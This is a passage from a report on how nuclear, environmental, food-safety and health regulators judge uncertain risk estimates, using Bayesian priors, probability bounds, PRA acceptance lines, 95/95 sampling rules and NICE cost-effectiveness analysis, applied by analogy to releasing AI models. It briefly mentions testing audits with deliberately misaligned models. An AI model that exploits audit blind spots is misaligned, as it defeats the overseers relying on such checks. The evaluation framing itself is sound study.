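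[y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx]

The analyst chooses the z that maximizes this. A very high z would almost certainly have produced a failure during the tests, while a z close to y adds little risk. The worst z lies in between and falls as the tests continue. The table gives some of the paper's results for a belief that the failure probability is at most 0.0005.

| Tests without failure | 90% confident beforehand | 95% confident | 99% confident |
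|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.0023 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00088 | 0.00057 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00069 | 0.00054 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00052 | 0.00050 |

An assessor who starts 90% confident that the failure probability is at most half the 10⁻³ target can use a figure below 10⁻³ after 100 failure-free tests, compared with the 2,995 needed for the simple 95% bound. The tests can be fewer because they only have to address the remaining 10% of the prior probability. In the running example, 100 models used without serious harm would be enough for a developer who could justify 90% confidence that R was at most 0.0005, but the tests themselves don't justify that confidence.

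However many tests succeed, the expected failure probability never falls below y, because the worst prior puts no probability on lower values. The assessor can avoid this limit by also stating some probability that the system is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in its intended use. If the assessor is 50% confident of perfection and 99% confident in the 0.0005 limit, 1,000 successful tests reduce the expected failure probability to 0.00019 but raise the worst-case probability of perfection only from 50% to 62%. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues apply a Bayesian approach to the probability of perfection itself in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*. Bishop and colleagues think that experts would find it easier to judge whether a simple, formally checked program is perfect than to judge a tiny failure rate, but few people would claim perfection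 for a large AI model.

The worst-case prior also depends on which probability is being estimated. Bishop and colleagues warn that a prior chosen to give the highest probability of failure on the next use may not give the highest probability of failure over a system's lifetime. An analyst who needs the lifetime figure has to work out the worst case for it separately.

### The dispute over precise probabilities

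Many Bayesians object to both methods. A decision-maker eventually has to act, and under the standard theory of rational choice they should compare the expected value of each option, which requires one probability for each outcome. With bounds from 5×10⁻⁷ to 4×10⁻², a developer still doesn't know whether to release a model. A developer who always acts on the upper bound decides as if the worst case were certain, and almost nothing new would be acceptable.

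They can also point out that bounds require precise assumptions too. The upper limit of 0.1 for h was treated as certain here, although the distribution used for sampling gave h a 5% chance of exceeding it. If the analyst let h and p take any value from 0 to 1, the range for R would also be 0 to 1, and the analysis would be useless.

Defenders of bounds answer that using a single prior assumes knowledge that nobody has. Between 0.001 and 0.1, a uniform distribution for h has a mean of about 0.05, and a log-uniform distribution has a mean of about 0.02. Knowing only the range gives no reason to choose one over the other. With the other inputs at base values, the mean of R is above the acceptance line under the uniform distribution but below it under the log-uniform one, so an arbitrary choice would determine the decision.

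The statistician Peter Walley explained imprecise probability in terms of betting. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if a model is misaligned. Someone might pay up to 1p for it but refuse to sell it for less than 50p. Walley thought it reasonable for a person with little information to have two prices and to decline to trade at any price in between, whereas a strict Bayesian would require a single fair price.

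Defenders also argue that bounds often settle whether a risk is acceptable. The risk is acceptable if the upper bound is below the acceptance line and too high if the lower bound is above it. Ferson and Tucker report that such clear results are surprisingly common, even when the inputs are very uncertain. They suggest spending effort on the cases where the line falls between the bounds, which helps only if more evidence can be gathered in time.

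Much of the disagreement is about whether several unfavourable values are likely to occur together. Ferson and Tucker consider the worst case for the dike plausible, because the ranges represent ignorance and there was no reason to think the true values were spread evenly within them. A Bayesian would answer that it is still unlikely for every estimate to be wrong in the same direction. That answer is good if the estimates come from separate measurements, but it is weaker if the same optimistic team produced them all, in which case the bounds are the better warning.

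Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, funded both of the Ferson reports and set challenge problems for a 2002 workshop to compare the methods directly. The simplest was to find the value of y = (a + b)ᵃ when a lies between 0.1 and 1 and b lies between 0 and 1. Interval analysis gives a range for y of 0.69 to 2 but no probabilities. Sampling both inputs uniformly gives about a 1% chance that y exceeds 1.8, but that figure comes entirely from the choice of uniform distributions. Harder versions supplied several experts' ranges, some of which conflicted.

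Participants used many methods, including ordinary probability, p-boxes and fuzzy sets. They disagreed about principles but largely agreed on the answers to the problems. Some thought ordinary probability could handle every kind of uncertainty, but most thought ignorance raised difficulties of its own. The exercise could not show which method leads to better decisions, because the problems had no real outcomes to check the answers against.

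### Official acceptance

EFSA has formally adopted probability bounds analysis as an option. Its guidance requires assessors to consider uncertainty in every assessment but lets them choose the method. Where an assessment involves several quantities that vary, such as diet and body weight, Benford and colleagues recommend starting with probability bounds. If the result is not clear enough for a decision, assessors can try different limits or move on to full distributions, in which case they must also specify how the inputs are related. An assessor who cannot narrow a probability from the full range of 0–100% should report the question as inconclusive.

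In *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, a companion to the guidance, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) call probability the preferred measure of uncertainty and discuss imprecise probabilities only briefly. They value bounds mainly because the calculation is simple and does not depend on how the inputs are related, rather than because they agree with the defenders on principle. EFSA planned to introduce the guidance in two stages, starting with its general scientific work in autumn 2018 (*New uncertainty approach to make advice 'more transparent and robust'*).

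The NRC and NICE rely on ordinary distributions. A p-box usually gives a range of means, so a licensee would still have to justify one of them to meet an NRC guideline that applies to the mean. NICE wants separate analyses for alternative distributions, which cover part of the range that a p-box would. Both bodies accept bounds for narrower purposes, such as screening out a minor hazard or showing that an uncertainty does not matter.

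British nuclear regulators have come closer to the concern behind cautious priors. After Sizewell B was licensed, members of an official study group suggested that safety claims should be "as confident as reasonably practicable", to match the existing rule that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. Nobody had adopted this suggestion by the time Bishop and colleagues wrote in 2011. The regulator's 2006 principles did require independent checks to build confidence in a safety system, including having people outside the supplier assess its test programme.

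## What nuclear regulators accepted as adequate

The NRC's present requirements grew out of a dispute over its first PRA. The study's reviewers could not say whether its risk estimate was wrong, but they were sure that it misstated the uncertainty in that estimate.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began the Reactor Safety Study in 1972 to help Congress decide whether to change the law on compensation for nuclear accidents. The study's final version (WASH-1400, October 1975) estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In its press release, the NRC put the chance that a reactor accident would kill a person living near a plant at 1 in 5 billion per year, and called the risk very low compared with other hazards.

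After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings, the NRC appointed seven reviewers, including past critics and defenders of the study, with the physicist Harold Lewis as chair. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found that the study gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which overstated the risk, and dealt poorly with common-cause failures, which understated it. The reviewers could not tell which errors were larger. They were certain that the error bands were too narrow, but wrote, "We cannot say by how much."

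For common-cause failures, the study's analysts often replaced a range of probabilities with the geometric mean of its two extremes. Suppose two safety systems each fail once in 1,000 demands. The probability that both fail together is 10⁻⁶ if their failures are independent, and 10⁻³ if whatever disables one always disables the other. The geometric mean is about 3×10⁻⁵. This figure does not reflect how the two systems are actually connected, and it hides the factor of 1,000 between the extremes.

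Lewis and colleagues also criticized the study for thin data, faulty statistics and a text so obscure that outsiders could not follow a calculation from start to finish. They said the obscurity had weakened peer review and that the study's staff had evaded some valid criticism. They singled out the Executive Summary, the part that most policymakers read, for underemphasizing the uncertainties.

They nevertheless called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. Where data were poor, they advised analysts to use a PRA to map how accidents could unfold, to state the limits of their knowledge, and not to feel pressured to put numbers on what they could not quantify. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that any PRA could give high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience.

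In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's Executive Summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. It told its staff not to use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any decision. Staff could still use PRA to compare accident sequences or designs. They could use it to estimate a system's absolute failure probability only if they had adequate data and either quantified the uncertainty or did a conservative analysis.

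The Electric Power Research Institute agreed with most of the review but had more confidence in the study's numbers than the reviewers did. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study had most likely overestimated the risk, and that any underestimate was by less than a factor of four.

Ten weeks after the NRC's announcement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A minor disturbance led to a valve sticking open, which let coolant escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The Reactor Safety Study had found that disturbances, small leaks and human errors contributed much of the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. The study's ranking of dangers had proved useful even though its estimate of the total risk was in doubt.

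PRA spread unevenly through the agency in the following years. In 1991 the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained that the staff's practices were inconsistent, which led the NRC (1994) to review them. In 1995 the Commission adopted a policy of using PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data could support it, and the staff then had to decide what counted as an adequate PRA result.

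### The acceptance lines for licence changes

The NRC's *RG 1.174* (Regulatory Guide 1.174), which covers changes to a plant's licensing basis, sets acceptance guidelines for both the plant's total core damage frequency (CDF) and the increase a change would cause.

| Increase in CDF, per reactor per year | The NRC's normal response |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Considers the change without a calculation of total CDF, unless there are signs that the total is well above 10⁻⁴ |
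| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Considers the change only if the licensee can reasonably show that total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Does not normally consider the change |

A second set of lines, each ten times lower, applies to the frequency of large early releases of radioactivity. The licensee has to satisfy both.

The lowest line reflects the precision of the models as well as a judgement about safety. Callan (1997), in the staff paper *Final Regulatory Guidance on Risk-Informed Regulation* (SECY-97-287), explained that 10⁻⁶ is about the smallest change a PRA can resolve. Minor choices in the calculation, such as the cutoff for discarding rare combinations of failures, can easily shift the result by more than that. The draft policy had allowed no increase at plants above the CDF line, and the staff found that this rule wasted effort on differences nobody could measure.

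A hundred changes that each raise core damage frequency (CDF) by just under 10⁻⁶ would together add almost 10⁻⁴, which is the limit on total CDF. The Commission therefore approved the rule for very small increases on the condition that licensees track the cumulative effect of their changes and NRC staff monitor it (Hoyle, 1998, *Staff Requirements*).

The NRC calls the lines "intentionally blurry" because PRA results are too approximate to put an application firmly on one side. A licensee just above a line can argue that part of its model is conservative or that the change has benefits the model omits. Licensees do not have this flexibility when the NRC lets them approve changes themselves. If a result then exceeds a guideline, the licensee cannot treat the guideline as met, but it may submit the case to the NRC for review.

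Besides meeting the lines, the change must comply with the regulations (or come with a request for an exemption), preserve several layers of protection, keep adequate safety margins and include a plan for monitoring. The NRC's *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017) distinguishes this "risk-informed" approach from a "risk-based" one, in which the decision would rest on the numbers alone. The course cites the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where leaking boric acid badly corroded the top of the reactor vessel, as an example of the danger of relying on the model. Engineers have sometimes greatly underestimated such corrosion because they misjudged the nature of the leak.

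### Why the mean decides

Callan's paper considered three ways to compare an uncertain result with a threshold. The NRC could compare the mean with the threshold. It could require a given level of confidence, typically 95%, that the true value was below the threshold. Or it could set one threshold for the mean and a higher one for the 95th percentile.

The staff found that none of the three options was clearly best in theory. All three discard part of the distribution, and both the mean and the high percentiles depend on the tails, whose shape is partly arbitrary. A 95th percentile can therefore give false assurance. The staff chose the mean mainly for consistency, because they had derived the acceptance lines from the Commission's safety goals, which the Commission meant to be compared with mean values. A percentile test would have required new lines and a policy decision about how much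 confidence was enough.

They also considered putting every uncertainty, including doubt about the form of the model, into a single distribution, but rejected this because the weights would express the analyst's opinions in a way reviewers could not easily see. Separate sensitivity studies keep the assumptions and their evidence visible. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1998) shows that the Commission approved this treatment of uncertainty.

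A plant can pass a test of its mean CDF and fail a test of its 95th percentile. Suppose a plant's CDF has a lognormal distribution with a mean of 5×10⁻⁵ and a 95th percentile ten times the median. The plant meets the NRC's threshold of 10⁻⁴, because its mean is half that. It would fail a 95% confidence test, because its 95th percentile is 1.9×10⁻⁴ and there is a 12% chance that the true CDF is above 10⁻⁴. To pass, its mean would have to fall to 2.7×10⁻⁵, assuming the same ratio of 95th percentile to median.

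The mean can be a stricter test than the 95th percentile, however. For a lognormal distribution, the mean exceeds the 95th percentile when that percentile is more than about 220 times the median. PRA results are rarely that uncertain, but a guess about an unprecedented kind of harm might be.

### More scrutiny near the line

Drouin and colleagues divide applications into four regimes according to how close the mean is to the acceptance line.

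| Regime | Mean result | What NRC reviewers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below the line by about a factor of ten or more | Generally accept a qualitative argument that parameter and model uncertainty do not affect the decision, and generally do not audit the PRA |
| 2 | Within about a factor of ten of the line, but not close to it | Look harder at what peer reviewers found and how the licensee responded; an audit is still unlikely |
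| 3 | Slightly below or slightly above the line | Expect compensatory measures, and probably audit the most important parts of the PRA |
| 4 | Clearly above the line | Usually refuse, unless the application lowers the plant's overall risk |

In every regime, reviewers check that the state-of-knowledge correlation does not affect the result and that monitoring would detect declining performance early enough.

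NRC staff use the mean to determine the regime, even when the upper tail extends into a worse one. For example, they treat an application as Regime 2 if the mean is in Regime 2 and the 95th percentile is in Regime 3. If the mean is in Regime 3, they may examine the distribution more closely.

In the running example, the best guess for R, 2.3×10⁻⁴, is in Regime 2. The mean is about 1.0×10⁻³, right on the acceptance line, so under this rule the application belongs in Regime 3, where the developer should expect an audit of its risk model. A developer who reported only the best guess would avoid that audit.

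### What a submission contains and why it may fail

Drouin and colleagues expect a submission to include:

- the scope of the PRA and the reason for leaving anything out
- the acceptance guidelines that apply
- an account of how the licensee treated uncertainty, including relevant findings from peer review
- the effect of parameter uncertainty on the results
- the relevant model uncertainties, the significant assumptions and their effects
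- an argument for accepting the result, with or without compensatory measures

If the total combines several hazards, the submission should also give each hazard's contribution separately. Analyses of fires and earthquakes are often more conservative than those of internal events, so a reader who sees only the total cannot tell how much of it comes from deliberate caution.

When the estimated risk increase is close to a threshold, the NRC also requires the licensee to discuss how realistically it modelled the main contributors to risk, how earlier changes have affected the plant's risk, what the proposed change would achieve, and whether it could achieve the same with a smaller increase. The last two points cover benefits and alternatives, which a comparison with a single threshold leaves out.

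For model uncertainty, the licensee must test reasonable alternatives to its assumptions. An alternative is reasonable if the technical community broadly accepts it and its technical basis is at least as sound as the original assumption's. The NRC does not require an exhaustive search. The results should generally stay in the same region of the guidelines under each alternative. If they do not, the licensee must explain why the alternative does not apply to its plant.

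NRC staff may reject the risk argument for any of the following reasons:

- The PRA omits something the decision needs, and the licensee has not justified the omission through adequate screening.
- The PRA has a significant technical flaw.
- The licensee has failed to identify the model uncertainties that could change the decision.
- The justification is too weak for a result so close to the line.

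Nuclear regulators do not reject an application over parameter uncertainty until they have also reviewed the model uncertainty, because the full justification may depend on both.

One weakness of the process is that it gives licensees more reason to look for errors when their first result is too high. In an industry example that Drouin and colleagues summarise, the first results suggested that the change could exceed the guidelines. The analysts removed some conservative assumptions from the fire model and added compensatory measures, and the change passed. Both steps may have been justified. But a licensee whose first result is comfortably low has no comparable reason to look for optimistic assumptions, so reviewers and independent peers have to do it.

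### Ways to offset an uncertainty

A licensee that cannot resolve an uncertainty can sometimes keep it from affecting the decision. The cleanest way is to narrow the request. For example, if the PRA does not cover fires, the licensee can exclude all fire-protection equipment from the proposed change, so that the change cannot affect the fire risk, whatever that risk is.

Compensatory measures counteract a known weakness. For example, a plant that temporarily removes a fire barrier might post someone to watch for fires. The licensee must show that the measure would work against the relevant accidents. A fire watch may catch a slow-growing fire but is useless against a violent electrical fault. The licensee should include the measure in the PRA where possible, and may not use it to replace a proper model. The NRC also objects if plants rely too heavily on procedures and patrols instead of built-in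 protection.

Monitoring is useful when nobody can predict what a change will do. If a plant relaxes its special requirements for less important equipment, the licensee assumes that the failure rate will rise by some factor, shows that the effect on risk would be small, and then checks that the actual rise stays within that factor. The check needs enough data to detect a larger rise. Suppose valves fail once in 1,000 demands and the licensee has allowed for a tripling. Over 300 demands, it would expect 0.3 failures at the old rate and 0.9 at the tripled rate, too few to tell the rates apart. It could distinguish them over 10,000 demands, when it would expect 10 and 30 failures.

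The licensee can also introduce the change gradually. The NRC accepts rapid, broad implementation when uncertainty is low, but expects a phased approach when uncertainty is higher and the change affects many parts of the plant. One concern is that making the same change everywhere at once could introduce a common cause of failure.

### Rules that set a level of confidence

For computer simulations of a loss-of-coolant accident, US regulators usually apply the 95/95 criterion rather than the mean. It requires the applicant to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the possible outcomes stay within the safety limit. The best-known limit is 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) for the metal tubes that hold the fuel. Since 1988, NRC rules (10 CFR 50.46) have allowed realistic simulations of these accidents if there is a high probability of staying within the limits, and NRC guidance accepts 95% as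 high enough.

Each simulation can be slow, so applicants want to run as few as possible. A formula that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941 gives the minimum. Let T be the unknown temperature that 95% of possible outcomes stay below. A run with randomly drawn inputs has a 95% chance of falling below T, so n independent runs all fall below it with probability 0.95ⁿ. The highest result is therefore above T with probability:

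1 − 0.95ⁿ

This reaches 95% when 0.95ⁿ is at most 0.05. With 58 runs, 0.95ⁿ is 0.051, and with 59 it is 0.048, so the applicant needs 59. If the hottest of the 59 runs is below 2,200°F, the applicant can make the 95/95 claim. The earlier test of an audit's miss rate used 59 deliberately misaligned models for the same reason.

The number of runs does not depend on how many inputs are uncertain or on how the results are distributed. But the formula accounts only for sampling error. If the input distributions are too narrow or the simulation omits some physics, the 95% confidence from 59 runs applies to the wrong set of outcomes.

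The applicant must also fix the number of runs in advance. A design that exceeds the limit in exactly 5% of cases has a 4.8% chance of staying within it in all 59 runs of a set. If the applicant could discard a failed set and draw another, up to five sets in all, the chance of obtaining a set with no failures would rise to 22%.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote an even more demanding sampling rule for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a New Mexico repository for waste from the US nuclear weapons programme. Under the EPA's containment standard, the chance that releases over 10,000 years exceed a set quantity must be below 1 in 10, and the chance that they exceed ten times that quantity must be below 1 in 1,000. The operator presents the possible releases as a family of curves of the kind Kaplan and Garrick recommended.

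40 CFR 194.34 requires enough curves that the highest exceeds the 99th percentile of all possible curves with at least 95% probability, at both levels of release. Replacing 0.95 with 0.99 in the derivation gives the condition 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so at least 299 curves are needed. The Department of Energy, which runs WIPP, used 300 curves in its 1996 application, in three sets of 100, and the EPA certified the repository in 1998.

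The EPA's rule requires 95% confidence that the mean of the curves meets the containment standard. The highest curve does not have to meet it, but the application must display the full range of curves so that readers can see the bad cases. In the running example, the 99th percentile of R is about 0.02, twenty times the acceptance line. A report modelled on the WIPP rule would probably show at least one value that high.

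### The British approach

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses two risk thresholds where the NRC often uses one. Its Safety Assessment Principles set a basic safety level of 10⁻⁴ per year and a basic safety objective of 10⁻⁶ per year for a member of the public's risk of death from accidents at a site. ONR expects a new facility to meet at least the basic safety level. Its inspectors need not press for further improvements if the risk is below the objective.

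Neither number alone determines whether a risk is acceptable, because the law requires operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. An operator must adopt a safety improvement unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, even if its risk estimate already meets the objective. An uncertain estimate therefore matters less than in the US system. The operator must also explain what more it could have done and why it did not.

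ONR expects sensitivity studies of the assumptions, data and methods behind a safety analysis, and it limits how much reliability an operator may claim from duplication. Suppose a system has four identical pumps, any one of which can do the job, and each fails once in 100 demands. If their failures were independent, the probability of all four failing would be 10⁻⁸. ONR does not generally accept a probability below 10⁻⁵ for common-cause failure of such a system, and the limit may be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³ if the system is complex or novel. ONR judges that data and methods cannot support lower figures. To claim greater reliability, the operator has to add a different kind of protection.

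In the earlier example of five passed audits, a regulator following ONR's practice would limit how much the developer could claim from repeating one audit and ask for a different kind of test.

### How the estimates compare with experience

Core damage is so rare that the historical record can test PRA only roughly. Power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, including about 5,000 in the United States. The table shows how the estimated core damage rate changes with the method of counting. The intervals assume that events are independent.

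| Count | Events | Rate per reactor-year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Three Mile Island | 1 | 2×10⁻⁴ | 5×10⁻⁶ to 1.1×10⁻³ |
| World, by accident: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1.5×10⁻⁴ | 3×10⁻⁵ to 4×10⁻⁴ |
| World, by reactor: the same, with three reactors at Fukushima | 5 | 2.5×10⁻⁴ | 8×10⁻⁵ to 6×10⁻⁴ |
| World, by reactor, with older partial melts | 8 | 4×10⁻⁴ | 1.7×10⁻⁴ to 8×10⁻⁴ |

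The older cases are Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980. In each, some of the fuel melted but most of the core survived.

The Reactor Safety Study's figure of 1 in 20,000 implies about one core melt in the world's experience so far. If that were the true average, the probability of three or more accidents would be 8%, which is low but not low enough to discredit the estimate. The probability of five or more independent meltdowns would be 0.4%. Whether the estimate is credible therefore depends largely on whether Fukushima's three meltdowns count as one accident or three.

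CDF is a rate per reactor, so the best estimate of the average should count all three meltdowns. But one tsunami caused all three, so they provide less evidence than three separate accidents would. The interval for five events should therefore be wider than the one in the table, and the 0.4% overstates the case against the study.

Defenders of PRA would also exclude Chernobyl, because no Western regulator licensed a reactor of that design. They would exclude the partial melts too, because those reactors differed greatly from modern ones. They add that the industry made changes after each accident, so the old rate should overstate today's risk. But analysts who drop every accident whose cause has since been fixed will always end up with an accident rate close to zero, even though the next accident may have a new cause.

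Critics think probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) are biased. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that they assume far fewer worker mistakes than operating experience shows. Fukushima supports a related complaint that PRAs can be incomplete, because a core damage frequency calculated only for internal events excludes tsunamis, however accurate it is. A fair test would compare the operating record with estimates that cover all hazards, which many older PRAs did not attempt.

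The operating record supports an average core damage rate of around 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, but it cannot confirm a claim of 10⁻⁵ for a particular modern plant. By the rule of three used earlier for failure-free tests, showing a rate below 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 reactor-years without core damage, fifteen times the world's total experience. Confidence in such a figure has to come from the analysis and from data on individual components.

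### The rules in 2026

Part 53 of the NRC's regulations, in force since April 2026, offers developers of any type of new reactor an alternative to the older licensing rules. Many of those rules are deterministic, which the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) defines as assessing safety without considering how probable events are. Part 53 gives risk assessment a larger role in reactor design.

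The version the NRC proposed in 2024 required a PRA, which developers would use with other methods to choose the accidents a plant must withstand. It also dealt with uncertainty outside the PRA by requiring layers of protection to compensate for gaps in knowledge, limits of the models and doubts about equipment and staff. Developers could not rely exclusively on any single design feature, human action or procedure. Some new reactors use liquid fuel and have no solid core to damage, so CDF does not suit every design. Applicants would therefore propose a broader measure of risk and a target for it.

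The standard for judging a PRA of such a reactor is provisional. The NRC issued a trial guide for reactors not cooled by ordinary water in March 2022, and the trial period ended in May 2024. According to a notice reposted by Daeryun Law, the agency has reissued the guide, again as a trial, because it considers actual applications the best way to resolve the remaining technical issues. The guide does not contain final staff positions.

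Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to license reactors faster. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page revision of its licensing rules. On 11 September it proposed changes to both licensing and oversight that, according to Newsroom America, would remove outdated requirements and give existing plants and new applicants more risk-informed flexibility. More decisions would then depend on risk estimates, so the quality of their uncertainty analysis would matter more.

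In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants use analyses and test data from reactors demonstrated under the Departments of Energy and War. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. A developer relying on audits of an earlier AI model would similarly have to identify what had changed.

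A rule announced in November narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose complaint led to the 1994 review of PRA practice. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies. The NRC says this preserves independent expert review while helping it meet the order's deadlines. Under the narrower remit, assumptions that look routine may get less outside scrutiny, and Lewis and colleagues found that inadequate outside scrutiny was one of the main faults of the Reactor Safety Study.

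## What health technology appraisers accepted as adequate

In the early 1990s, health economists often published cost-effectiveness estimates with no sensitivity analysis. Briggs (1995), in *Handling Uncertainty*, cites two reviews from 1992. In one, only 16% of economic analyses carried out alongside randomised trials included a sensitivity analysis. In the other, 79% of cost-utility studies, which measure benefits in units such as QALYs, included one, but the reviewer judged just over half of these sensitivity analyses to be limited in scope.

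According to *Nice Guidelines For Economic Evaluation* (Sculpher, Claxton and colleagues, 2004), NICE published its first guidance on methods in 2001. In April 2004 it issued a new guide that required a probabilistic sensitivity analysis with every economic model, mainly because one-way analyses, best and worst cases, and scenarios cannot represent uncertainty in more than two or three inputs at once. NICE also considered sampling the only reliable way to estimate mean costs and benefits when a model is non-linear. The running example showed why, since the mean of R was far above the central guess.

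### Objections to compulsory sampling

Critics objected during the consultation on the guide and afterwards. Claxton, Sculpher and colleagues (2005), some of whom had helped to write the guidance, replied in *Probabilistic sensitivity analysis for NICE technology assessment* that the analysis was "not an optional extra". They argued that the decisions NICE has to make justify the requirement.

NICE, like a nuclear regulator, can ask for more evidence, and whether that evidence is worth its cost depends on the spread of possible benefits. The spread therefore matters even if a health service with a fixed budget should choose treatments on expected benefit alone.

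Another complaint is that the distributions are arbitrary. NICE's 2004 guide addressed this by requiring analysts to choose each distribution to represent the evidence and to justify the choice. Leaving an input fixed is also an assumption, because it treats the value as known exactly.

Sampling the inputs also cannot show whether the model has the right structure. Claxton and colleagues proposed repeating the whole probabilistic analysis under each set of structural assumptions, which multiplies the computing time, and leaving the committee to judge which set is most credible.

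Computing time was already a problem for some models. If a model simulates 10,000 patients and the analyst draws 1,000 sets of inputs, the computer must simulate 10 million patients. In *Probabilistic analysis and computationally expensive models*, Griffin, Claxton and colleagues (2006) examined whether probabilistic analysis was appropriate for such models and how NICE appraisals used patient-level simulation. The 2004 guide allowed an exception for models that were too slow to sample, but analysts had to say so and justify their choice of model.

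Some analysts still reject sampling when they have almost no data. *Prediction of Relapse Using Digital Technology in People in Recovery* (2026) describes an early economic model of an app for people recovering from substance use disorders. Its authors thought that a probabilistic analysis would give a false impression of accuracy before a clinical trial had measured how well the app worked, so they varied each input by 20% instead. They also calculated how effective the app would have to be at a given price, and what price a given effect would justify.

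The concern about false accuracy was reasonable, since a smooth distribution can make a guess look like a measurement. But a uniform 20% range has no better basis. The threshold calculations, which needed no range, were more useful.

### What NICE requires in 2026

NICE last updated its manual on 31 March 2026. The section on uncertainty repeats most of the 2004 requirements and adds more detail. A submission should include:

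- an overall assessment that compares the effects of the different types of uncertainty, says whether the analyses capture them adequately, and identifies those that more evidence or expert advice is unlikely to reduce
- a justification for each distribution and a statement of the assumed correlations
- enough runs to make the sampling error small
- the probability that the treatment is cost-effective at £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, and the error probability, which is the chance that it is not

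NICE's committee should take its preferred incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) from the probabilistic analysis when possible, unless the model is linear. In a linear model, using the mean of every input gives the mean result, so sampling would not change the estimate. Anyone who relies on a deterministic result, which comes from a single run with fixed inputs, has to justify it. Scenario analyses should generally be probabilistic too, although NICE accepts that sampling every scenario may be impractical.

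NICE also says that doubt about an input is generally not a reason to leave it out of the sampling. If the developers of the app model had submitted it for appraisal, they would therefore have had to give the app's effectiveness a wide distribution, perhaps by consulting experts.

NICE gives tornado diagrams a supporting role. It calls one-way and best- or worst-case analyses important for finding the influential inputs and explaining what drives the model, and says a tornado diagram may be a useful way to present them. It considers deterministic analysis less suitable for making the decision when the model is non-linear. In 2004, it discussed one-way analysis of uncertain inputs mainly to point out its limits.

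### Reading the results: a worked example

The drug in the earlier ICER example costs £15,000 more than the existing treatment and adds half a QALY, so its ICER is £30,000 per QALY. Suppose these figures are averages from a probabilistic analysis with five equally likely runs. A real analysis would use thousands, but five are enough to show how the outputs work. Net benefit is again the value of the extra QALYs minus the extra cost.

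| Run | Extra cost | Extra QALYs | Net benefit at £25,000 per QALY | Net benefit at £35,000 per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £14,000 | 0.2 | −£9,000 | −£7,000 |
| 2 | £16,000 | 0.3 | −£8,500 | −£5,500 |
| 3 | £15,000 | 0.4 | −£5,000 | −£1,000 |
| 4 | £14,000 | 0.5 | −£1,500 | £3,500 |
| 5 | £16,000 | 1.1 | £11,500 | £22,500 |
| Mean | £15,000 | 0.5 | −£2,500 | £2,500 |

The cost-effectiveness plane is a chart with extra QALYs on the horizontal axis and extra cost on the vertical axis. Each run is a dot. Dots below a line through the origin with a slope of £35,000 per QALY represent good value, and dots above it represent poor value. Only runs 4 and 5 fall below the line. Any run in which the drug did harm would appear to the left of the vertical axis.

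The cost-effectiveness acceptability curve shows the share of runs in which the drug is good value at each price per QALY. Here the share is 20% at £25,000, 40% at £35,000 and 60% at £40,000. The error probability is therefore 60% at £35,000.

Yet the mean net benefit at £35,000 is positive, because the large gain in run 5 outweighs the losses in runs 1 to 3. A committee that wanted the most expected health for its money would fund the drug even though it was probably not cost-effective. R in the running example is similarly skewed.

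NICE also asks for the acceptability frontier, a curve meant to stop readers from choosing an option only because it has the highest probability of being cost-effective. At each price, the frontier shows this probability for the option with the highest mean net benefit. That option is the existing treatment below £30,000 and the new drug above it. The frontier is 80% at £25,000 and 40% at £35,000.

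None of these charts shows how much a wrong decision would cost. The expected value of perfect information does. Suppose that the committee could learn which run was true before deciding. At £35,000 per QALY, it would fund the drug only in runs 4 and 5, with an average net benefit of:

(£3,500 + £22,500) / 5 = £5,200

Funding the drug without that knowledge gives £2,500. The difference, £2,700 per patient, is the expected value of perfect information. For 10,000 patients, that comes to £27 million, the most that any research on the drug could be worth. A real study would be worth less because it would leave some doubt and take time.

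At £25,000 per QALY, the committee would refuse the drug, with a 20% chance of being wrong. The value of perfect information is £11,500 / 5, or £2,300 per patient. The chance of a wrong decision is a third of what it was at £35,000, but the expected cost of the uncertainty is almost the same. A decision-maker who saw only the error probabilities would misjudge the value of further research.

Analysts can similarly calculate how much it would be worth to learn one input alone. NICE suggested this in 2004 as a way to set research priorities, but does not ask for it in the uncertainty section of its current manual.

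### What submissions contained

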